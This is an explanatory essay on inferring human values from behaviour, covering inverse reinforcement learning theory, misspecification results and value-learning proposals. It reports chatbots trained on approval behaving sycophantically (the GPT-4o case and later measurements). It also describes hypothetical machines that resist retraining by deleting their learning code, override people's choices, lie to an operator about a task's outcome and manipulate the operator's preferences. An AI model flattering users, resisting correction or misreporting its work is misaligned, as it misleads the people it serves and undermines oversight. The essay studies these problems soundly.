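- In the second, 71 people saw one of the routes with no background and wrote their own explanations. Many suggested false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open. The program and the participants agreed on the three likeliest kinds of explanation for each route, and both ranked temptation below false beliefs and simple preferences.
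- In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% of them inferred that the person preferred the café.

The last result is weak, because 54% of 50 people is 27, too few to rule out an even split. It still suggests that many people don't simply count visits. But all three experiments tested only whether the program agreed with human observers. They couldn't test whether either was right, because the diners were imaginary and had no real preferences. Evans and colleagues said finding a better standard was a priority for further work.

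They also chose which mistakes the program would consider. If someone made a mistake that was not on the list, the program would have to attribute it to a preference, a false belief or noise. The program could not safely work out the list from behaviour alone, as Christiano argued and Armstrong and Mindermann later proved.

### How small an error can mislead

No error model will describe people perfectly, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct values. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford University have studied this mathematically. Their theorems describe what a machine would learn from unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the machine's assumptions or from different reward functions that would produce the same behaviour.

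Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the assumption of noisy rationality can tolerate some error. A machine that assumes noisy rationality will still learn which actions are best if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other. The person at the doughnut shop does not meet this condition. If they had chosen the café on 6 visits in 10, the machine would have ranked the meals correctly, though it would have estimated the difference between them as 0.4 instead of 4. Ng and Russell's original assumption, that people always choose the best action, does not tolerate such error.

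Getting β wrong is harmless on its own. If the machine used β = 0.5 at the doughnut shop, it would double the inferred difference from 2.2 to 4.4 but still rank the same meal higher. The machine therefore doesn't need an accurate estimate of how careless people are, provided their carelessness is random.

Mistakes about the discount rate are more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that a machine with nearly the right rate is not guaranteed to learn nearly the right values. They had supposed in 2022 that it would, but left the question for later.

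The reason is that some large rewards can cancel out, leaving behaviour unchanged. Suppose a person multiplies each reward by 0.91 for every step of delay, while the machine assumes 0.90. A reward function could give 900 extra points for setting off to the café and take away 1,000 one step later. At the machine's rate these cancel out, because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so the machine has no evidence against them. At the person's real rate they add up to 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10, which is enough to cancel the value of the café meal. With larger rewards, an even smaller error in the rate would have the same effect.

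Skalse and Abate measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every way of behaving in the same order. They showed that an error about the discount rate or about what each action leads to, however small, can leave the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. They also found that a very small change in the observed behaviour can greatly change the inferred values.

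These are worst cases, and a machine that favours simple reward functions would be unlikely to choose one with a 900-point gift and a 1,000-point charge. Skalse and Abate accept that designers might avoid the problem by restricting which reward functions the machine considers, but the designers would then have to make sure the right one was still included. The distance measure also compares only the order of people's preferences, not their strength, so a large distance may mean little real harm for someone who is almost indifferent.

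Another difficulty arises even when the machine's error model is correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Membership costs 1 point, exercising costs 16 one step later, and the benefits are worth 30 a step after that. With hyperbolic discounting, the plan looks worthwhile from home:

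−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

At the gym, exercising no longer seems worth it:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

A naive person joins a gym and never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate prove that even if a machine knows how such a person discounts the future and has unlimited data, several reward functions will generally fit the person's behaviour. Some of these imply different answers about what the person should do if they discounted consistently, and a machine would need to know that to help them overcome temptation. The café example had a single solution because it allowed rewards only for the two meals. If each step of the walk could also carry a reward, other reward functions would fit the same choices.

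*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a demonstrator who is only slightly mistaken about the task. In the settings it covers, the machine's learned reward works in new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own judgement would. But the demonstrator's mistake remains, and "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias". The result also requires the person's behaviour to fit a reward function close to the right one, whereas the behaviour at the doughnut shop fits one that is 6 points out.

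Other researchers have tried to correct particular errors in the standard model. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision can look like a mistake because the record is incomplete. A doctor might choose an unusual treatment after noticing something that wasn't recorded in the patient's file. They search for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's decisions look optimal.

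*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that people behave the same way throughout, because someone may still be finding out what they like. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer how people's attention distorts their plans. Each should help with the mistake it describes, but Skalse and Abate's results mean that a more realistic error model does not guarantee more accurate inferred values.

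### Chatbots trained on approval

Companies that train chatbots face the same problem, because they use people's reactions to decide which answers are good. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question, and a separate model learns to give each answer a score. It fits the scores to the comparisons using this formula:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

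This is noisy rationality with two options and β = 1. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that get high scores. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but if people consistently like praise more than it helps them, their errors will all favour flattering answers. If they chose a flattering answer over a frank one 9 times in 10, the flattering answer would score 2.2 points higher, as the doughnut did, even if most of them later regretted taking its advice.

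OpenAI saw the effect of such a bias in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or please the user *sycophancy*.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up reflects how a user feels on reading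 an answer, much as a purchase at the doughnut shop reflects what the person wants at the counter.

More user feedback did not reveal the problem before launch. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, then began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

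This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data. The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The account does show that OpenAI used people's approval as evidence in both training and testing, and that its use in testing could not correct its use in training because both had the same bias.

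### How common flattery is

Chatbots still flatter users, though the figures depend on what researchers count. Some test whether a model agrees with a false statement, while others look for excessive praise or for criticism that the model should have given and didn't.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or breaking the law. In one case reported by The Decoder, a user described having feelings for a junior colleague. A human called the user's behaviour toxic and predatory, while Anthropic's Claude praised the user's "honorable path".

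Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people, which they describe in a 2025 preprint. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else, and it increased their trust in the chatbot. That trust gives developers an incentive to keep the flattery. A developer that relied on users' ratings would struggle to notice the harm, because the people affected would probably rate the chatbot highly.

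Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often Claude was sycophantic in about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another Claude model judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

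These percentages can't be compared directly with the 49% that Cheng and colleagues found, because that figure is a comparison with human answers, not a share of conversations. Anthropic's automated judge may also have misclassified some conversations, although staff checked a small sample by hand.

Anthropic then tried to reduce the problem by training on invented conversations about relationships, in which users pushed back in the ways that had led Claude to give in. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when advising on relationships, and it also improved in other areas. Anthropic could not say how much of this came from the new training because it had also changed other things.

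The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The blogger Sean Goedecke suspects that newer models are learning to flatter more subtly, for example by disagreeing with clever people in a way that doesn't make them feel stupid. Goedecke gives an example but no measurements. Still, a test that treats willingness to disagree as a sign of frankness could miss this kind of flattery.

It is also unclear whether people who enjoy flattery are making a mistake. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which Goedecke calls its most sycophantic model, some users protested under the slogan #keep4o. If we assume noisy rationality, their protest is strong evidence that the model's answers were good. OpenAI and Anthropic treated flattery as a fault because it conflicted with their written standards for how a chatbot should behave, and they could not have reached that judgement from the ratings alone.

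## Why more observation cannot separate values from mistakes

A thumbs-up captures very little of what a person does. In the 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano considered the fullest possible record. He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. One entry shows that the person takes the cake when offered cake or fruit after a light lunch. Another shows what they would take if they had just read an article about diabetes. The machine never needs to watch the person again, because it can look up what they would do in any situation.

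The machine still has to work out, at least roughly, what the person wants. Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem*, because a real machine would have far less data and computing power. He thought even the easy version "remains wide open".

### Why perfect prediction is not enough

Researchers usually improve a model of human behaviour by making its predictions more accurate. That method can't help here because the table's predictions are already perfect. A machine that follows the table will do exactly what the person would have done, including taking the cake and losing at chess in the same way. In Christiano's words, a perfectly accurate model leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther".

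To do better than the person, the machine has to act differently from them in some situations but not in others. Where it should differ depends on an error model, which classifies some of the person's behaviour as mistaken. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair". Ordinary training can't identify the right error model, because two that imply the same behaviour predict it equally well.

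He also doubted that researchers could write the error model by hand. Noisy rationality wrongly assumes that people are rational agents with some noise added, and he expected a description of all their imperfections to be about as hard to write as a complete model of their behaviour. Asking what the human brain is optimising would not help either, since the most likely principled answer is something like "reproductive success", which nobody hopes the machine will pursue.

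Christiano conceded that the problem does not affect narrow tasks. When someone drives from one place to another, their goal is fairly clear, and a simple model of their errors is close enough. He did not expect the same method to work for designing a city or running a company.

Later work supports the concession. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. The review also cites a study in which researchers inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about their own serves. They could do this because they assumed that a server wants to win the game, but nobody can assume the goal when trying to find out what a person wants from life.

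### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, represents what the person values as scores from −1 to 1. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and weakness of will.

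A planner and a reward function form a *compatible pair* if together they produce exactly the behaviour in the table, which Armstrong and Mindermann call π:

p(R) = π

Their Theorem 1 holds that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-step proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the actions listed in the table. This planner produces the person's behaviour whichever reward function it receives, so even the complete table cannot rule out any reward function.

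Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some ambiguity about rewards, but the kinds they knew about are milder than the one in Theorem 1. Doubling every reward, for example, does no harm because the person's choices and ranking stay the same. Other ambiguities disappear once a machine has watched the person in enough different environments, provided it knows how the person plans. More observation can't remove the ambiguity in Theorem 1, because the table already covers every environment.

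Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra premise. Here the table corresponds to the "is" and the reward function to the "ought".

The machine might try to play safe by choosing actions that are acceptable under every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how little this can achieve. The *regret* of a course of action is the amount of reward it loses compared with the best one. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which:

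regret ≥ ½ × the largest regret possible

Suppose the machine has to serve either cake or fruit, and one of them is worth 1 to the person and the other −1. Serving the wrong one has a regret of 2, the largest possible. If the machine can't tell which is which, it can toss a coin, which gives an expected reward of 0 and a regret of 1. That is half the maximum regret, and no other policy can guarantee a lower one.

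### Four explanations of a slice of cake

Most of the planners that Theorem 1 allows are absurd, but a machine has to have some reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any behaviour perfectly:

- An indifferent planner follows the table regardless of reward, and every action has a reward of 0.
- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the person gets 1 point for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else.
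- A third planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the person gets −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else.

When someone takes cake over fruit, all three explain the choice, and so does temptation:

| Explanation | Value of cake | Value of fruit | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| They take the cake whatever it is worth to them | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular, because no outcome is better than another |
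| They take whatever they value most | 1 | 0 | Serve cake |
| They take whatever they value least | −1 | 0 | Keep cake away from them |
| They value their health but give in to temptation | 0 | 1 | Serve fruit, or keep cake out of the house |

The last two explanations would lead a machine to treat the person similarly at the table but not elsewhere. Suppose the person looks both ways before crossing a road. A machine that attributes the cake to temptation can still treat this as sensible, but one that assumes they always do what they value least would try to stop them looking.

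Watching for longer doesn't help. Suppose the person starts taking a longer route home to avoid the bakery. Evans and colleagues' program would treat the detour as evidence of temptation, but the greedy explanation also fits, since under it the person gets a point for every step of the detour. The program could learn from the detour only because its designers had excluded explanations like this one.

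Asking the person runs into the same problem. Saying "I wish I hadn't eaten that" is also behaviour, so the table includes it and all three degenerate pairs predict it. Most people would take the remark as evidence of the person's values, which requires an assumption about when people mean what they say.

Even the right explanation of a person's behaviour would not make the machine safe. If the person values fruit but keeps taking cake, the machine can score higher by controlling their choices than by leaving them alone. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a robot that served human preferences as well as possible "would take control away from an irrational human". They noted that their model could not yet represent self-determination.

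### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this principle doesn't rule out a planner that exists only to reproduce a table. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so the simplest pair of planner and reward function is the one with the shortest program.

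Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of a person's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns any compatible pair into a program that reproduces the same behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than 1,000,000 bits. The indifferent pair needs only the behaviour program, an instruction to ignore rewards and a reward of 0 for everything, which might take 1,000,100 bits. The other two degenerate pairs need only a few more instructions. All three are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

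Simplicity is even less help against a pair that reverses everything. Take the correct planner and reward function, whatever they are. Change the sign of every reward, so that the best outcomes become the worst, and change the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever it is given. The two changes cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair predicts exactly the same behaviour, but a machine that used the reversed reward function would work towards whatever the person most wanted to avoid. The reversal adds only two minus signs to the program, and perhaps not even those, because a program that minimises a function is as short as one that maximises it.

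Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other ways to measure simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, because that pair only runs the behaviour program. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows a reward of 0 for everything, which is as simple as possible, and a similar limit on planners still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow a mixture that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

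### How much the argument proves

Theorem 1 is certain, but the argument about simplicity has two weaker points. One is that a program's length depends on its language. Somebody could design a language in which the correct pair of planner and reward function was named "0" and every other pair took millions of characters to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limited their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform basic operations such as changing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

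The other weak point is the claim that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative arguments. They cite an experiment in which people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. The table records what each person would pay, but the correct pair also has to imply how far the number distorted each price, and why it seemed to distort the price of chocolate more than that of wine. They infer that the correct pair contains much information that the table lacks.

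This doesn't quite follow. If people's behaviour really does result from certain biases acting on certain values, the shortest program for that behaviour might work the same way. In the invented example, the correct pair would then take about 1,000,000 bits, and the indifferent pair would be slightly longer because its behaviour program would contain the correct pair. Physicists similarly expect real laws to describe their data more briefly than a "law" that listed every event in history, though such a list would also fit all the data.

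But physicists can check their laws by predicting the results of new experiments, whereas every compatible pair of values and planner makes the same predictions about the person. The shortest program for a brain might not divide into values and a planner, or might divide in a way nobody would recognise. So the objection weakens the claim that simplicity favours the wrong answer, but it gives designers no reason to trust simplicity to find the right one. It also doesn't affect Theorem 1 or most of the problem of the reversed pair.

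### The assumptions people share

People judge each other's mistakes all the time, although the theorem applies to them too. If someone stirs salt into their tea, takes a sip and grimaces, onlookers conclude that they wanted sugar. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared *normative assumptions*, premises that observation alone cannot supply about what counts as a mistake or a value. Two such assumptions might be that people usually have some reason for what they do and that a grimace is a bad sign.

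This agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's choices between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A machine with widely shared assumptions could probably recognise the salt as a mistake, but it would have more trouble with the cake, because people disagree about when giving in to a pleasure is a mistake.

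Economists also need such assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a researcher can always fit a person's choices perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If someone takes cake 9 times in 10 and fruit otherwise, cake gets ln(0.9) ≈ −0.1 and fruit gets ln(0.1) ≈ −2.3, and noisy rationality then predicts cake 9 times in 10. To infer more than these frequencies, economists often assume a value for one option in each situation. A 2026 study of serialised-fiction readers, for example, assumed that giving up on a story was worth 0. If such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the data perfectly.

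The theorem doesn't establish how many assumptions a machine needs, and a few may let it learn a lot. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a machine can identify a person's reward function if the person is fully rational and the machine can choose which tasks to set them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone who is still learning what to do. If the machine assumes only that the person will eventually do about as well as they could have, it can learn their favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the others. If it assumes noisy rationality, it can also estimate how much they value each action.

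The assumptions may not have to be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes a worst case like Skalse and Abate's, in which a small error in the model of the person badly distorts the inferred rewards. But it also identifies plausible conditions under which the error in the rewards grows only in proportion to the model's error. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves saw "no reason for despair" and hoped that a minimal set of assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

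### Learning the biases from data

Researchers could try to have a machine learn people's biases instead of listing them by hand. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this idea. It gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A machine that instead attributed the missed deadline to a preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they could enjoy writing it again.

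Because Theorem 1 made the task impossible without assumptions, Shah and colleagues looked for weak ones. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person's planning is close to optimal or that the machine already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

They tested the method on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small mazes with rewards in certain squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half of them also made random errors. A neural network learned how each kind planned and what it wanted from 8,000 examples. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the values the network had inferred:

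| What the machine assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67% |
| The person is noisily rational | 80% |
| The person plans nearly perfectly, with details learned from data | 86% |
| The machine knows the rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 examples | 90% |

Learning the biases therefore worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but a neural network is an imprecise planner. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the learning methods collected about 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for a method that used an exact planner.

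Another test by Shah and colleagues is the most direct evidence for Christiano's argument. The network normally began as a nearly perfect planner and then adjusted to the data. When they left out that starting point, the share of the reward fell to about 3%, which shows that the network had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. But its predictions of the person's behaviour improved. For a person who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves in new mazes, compared with 64% with the starting point.

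The starting point was a normative assumption, which was roughly true here because Shah and colleagues had designed the simulated people. Real people may plan very differently in different parts of their lives. Someone can be careful with money but bad at meeting deadlines, so what a machine learns about their planning in one area could mislead it in the other.

### Looking inside the brain

Theorem 1 concerns behaviour, so a machine that could also see how the person reached a decision would have more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand. Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he may have a stronger one. Alice calls his bet, and her call fits two explanations. She may want to win the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and be judging her chances by his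 confidence.

If Alice were a computer program, her code could show why she calls. One version calculates the odds from the cards and calls if she will probably win, and the other judges Bob's behaviour and calls if she will probably lose. But the code shows this only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. The programmer chose the program's labels, but a brain has none, so researchers have to decide what each pattern of activity means.

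Muehlhauser and Helm suggested that the brain's model-based system, which plans ahead, may contain a "hidden" utility function that people's choices don't consistently reflect because of habit. If so, researchers might be able to read a consistent set of values directly from that system, even though economists had failed to find one in people's behaviour. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) similarly proposes training machines to infer rewards from a person's brain states as well as their behaviour.

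In the cake example, a brain scan might show that habit drove the choice while the model-based system favoured fruit. That would be evidence for temptation that no record of behaviour could provide, but it would not show that the model-based system should take priority. Muehlhauser and Helm preferred that system because they thought people would endorse it on reflection, which is a normative assumption. The assumption is reasonable for cake, but less so for someone whose careful plans serve an ambition that makes them miserable.

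*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a proposal by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes to study the innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that supply the brain's rewards, especially those behind social behaviour. Byrnes estimates that about 96% of the brain learns from scratch during a person's life, and he considers the result in an adult too complex to understand directly. The innate circuits are much simpler, so studying them is more manageable, but it would explain where people's values come from more than what those values are. For example, an innate liking for sweet food helps to explain why someone eats cake, but it doesn't show whether they would rather be healthy.

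Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internal states. They are writing about AI agents, but their main example is a mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese. The mouse might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Researchers can train a program to detect goals in a system's internal states, but they must first classify examples as goal-directed. The same difficulty would arise with brain data, since researchers would have to decide which activity counted as valuing something before they could look for it.

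### Inferring values from other values

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that if a machine had somehow identified some of a person's values correctly, it could work out many of the rest without seeing any more behaviour. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. De Font-Reaulx infers this from what scorpions do and from the cousin's probable wish to stay healthy and unhurt, without having seen how the cousin behaves around scorpions.

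Many values are instrumental in this way, meaning that people value one thing because it helps them get another. De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating the value of an outcome by adding its value for its own sake to the difference it makes to other things the person values. In one example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to her, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%:

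value of the vaccine = (0.04 × −100) − (0.10 × −100) = 6

A utility function could record that Miriam gives the vaccine a value of 6, but not that she does so to avoid the flu. A machine given her reason could predict that she would skip the vaccine if she were already immune. Having people's reasons would also help with options that nobody has had before. The heating controller, for example, could infer from the occupants' desire to stay alive that they want fresh air, even though its log never shows them choosing it.

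De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, but the argument supports only the narrower claim that a machine doesn't need a separate entry for every scorpion and vaccine. People could still value many things for their own sake, and the machine would have to get those right. If it started with reversed values and thought Miriam wanted flu, the same calculation would lead it to keep her away from the vaccine.

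The method also doesn't separate values from mistakes. A machine that knew the cake eater cared about health could infer that they would rather have fruit, but this would contradict their observed choice, and the machine would still need an assumption about which to trust. In a similar case, someone smokes only because they falsely believe that it will hardly affect their health. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the machine should help them get what they want now or what they would want if they knew the truth.

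## Learned and idealised values as the proposed alternatives

A smoker who doesn't believe smoking is harmful would probably choose differently with better information. Many of the writers who rejected handwritten goals hoped a machine could take such corrections into account. Some wanted it to learn from outcomes that people had deliberately judged, some wanted it to work out what people would choose if they knew more, and others wanted it to stay unsure of its goal and keep learning from people. Each proposal still faces the earlier problems, because a goal can leave something out and the evidence for it can contain people's mistakes.

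### Learning from labelled examples

Soares thought a machine might learn to recognise good outcomes the way it learns to recognise cats, from examples that people have labelled. Trainers might rate cases of happy people highly and cases of pointless suffering poorly. The machine would then predict each plan's outcome, rate it and choose the plan with the highest rating. A label is better evidence than an entry in the heating log, because somebody considered the outcome and judged it. However, unlike a picture of a cat, which is a fixed set of pixels, a future outcome exists only in the machine's model of the world.

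A machine that learns its values may resist further training, just as a machine with a fixed utility function may resist having it replaced. If a half-trained machine gives high ratings to the smiling models from Hibbard's proposal, it can predict that more training would make it build fewer of them. It then has a reason to delete the part of itself that learns. Programmers could lock that code, but Soares doubted that anyone could trust a lock on a machine that understands and can modify itself. He wanted the machine to give the deletion itself a low rating from the start, but knew of no complete proposal for achieving this. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, described a machine that learns its values as also selecting the values it will come to have.

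The machine's concepts may also change. Soares imagined programmers who want a machine to produce diamond. They label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the machine's model of the world. Then the machine adopts nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic atoms. The tool finds no carbon, so every outcome gets the same rating. The machine still gives a tiny probability to theories in which carbon atoms are basic. Its plans affect its score only under those theories, so those theories would determine everything it did.

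A person would recognise that a nucleus with six protons is carbon. Soares hoped that machines could learn to attach old labels to new concepts in the same way, but thought this would take new ideas. Diamond is an easy case because chemists agree about what it is. Finding the right match for "person" or "freedom" in an unfamiliar theory of the world would be harder.

### The tank photographs

A machine can also learn the wrong lesson from correct labels, as in the story of the army's neural network and the tanks. Muehlhauser and Helm and Soares all cite a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus for this story. The article has the tanks in sunshine, as do Muehlhauser and Helm, but Soares reversed the weather.

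The tank experiment probably never happened. Gwern collected many versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They differ on the decade, the army and whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood, and none can be traced to a report of the failure. The most likely origin is a talk in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks in photographs. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting after the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. Gwern thinks the speaker may have been describing work by Kanal and Randall, whose team was already removing differences in overall brightness from its images.

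Real classifiers do make this kind of error, though usually less completely. One older system recognised horses by the copyright watermarks on their photographs. In 2011 Torralba and Efros tested a system that had learned to recognise cars from one collection of images, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 36% on another collection. Some of what it had learned was specific to the first collection. Gwern concludes that the legend exaggerates a real problem. A partly right classifier is more dangerous when used as a goal, however, because an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, including things that merely fool the classifier.

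Soares worried about a training set in which everything that looks like a happy person is a happy person. A machine trained on it could learn to value only the appearance of happiness. A smiling animatronic figure with a low rating would show the difference, but the trainers might never think to include one. Learning values from examples therefore shares a problem with writing them down, because people who can't list everything they value also can't be sure their examples cover it all.

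The machine could ask the programmers about whatever the examples leave open, but it might not reach the important questions soon enough. Soares imagined a machine that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. The programmers lose interest before it asks whether brains are necessary.

A machine with a good model of people would know that they care more about brains than about wind. Soares therefore considered a "do what I mean" design, which works out the operator's preferences from a model of the operator. Such a machine would have to give weight to what really happens as well as to what the operator sees. Otherwise, if the operator asked it to hide a friend who was in danger, it could abandon the friend somewhere unsafe, report that the friend is safe and spend the savings on the operator.

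The machine could also change the operator's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Designers can't simply forbid it to influence the operator, since every question it asks has some influence. Because the operator makes mistakes, the machine would also need a normative assumption to tell preferences from errors.

### What people would want if they knew more

"Do what I mean" might be enough for a task such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions. Soares thought it would not be enough when people don't know what they mean, as when they ask for whatever they would want after more thought. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended a family of existing philosophical theories about this, called *ideal preference* theories, which define what is good for people by what they would prefer under better conditions.

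Philosophers differ on the conditions for idealising a person's values. Richard Brandt, in 1979, asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. David Lewis, in 1989, asked what people would value if they could fully imagine having it. In 1986, Peter Railton used the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him.

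Yudkowsky applied this approach to everyone at once in 2004. He defined humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and met some further conditions:

- Knowing more corrects false beliefs, such as Fred's about the diamond.
- Thinking faster finds plans that people would reach eventually. Someone who is building an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to get a banana might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.
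- Being closer to the people we wish we were removes desires that we disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky would not count it as part of his volition.
- Growing up further together means predicting how people would influence one another, instead of what each would decide alone in a padded cell.

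The machine would act where the resulting wishes agree. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted the machine to need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. For example, if our distant future selves prized cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the machine shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it should probably stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes turned out too unpredictable or contradictory, the machine should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

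This approach was partly motivated by the possibility that the programmers might be wrong about morality. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and something that seems harmless today may horrify later generations. Handwritten principles would preserve such errors. Yudkowsky meant his proposal as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that would determine what procedure people want and could then replace itself with that one.

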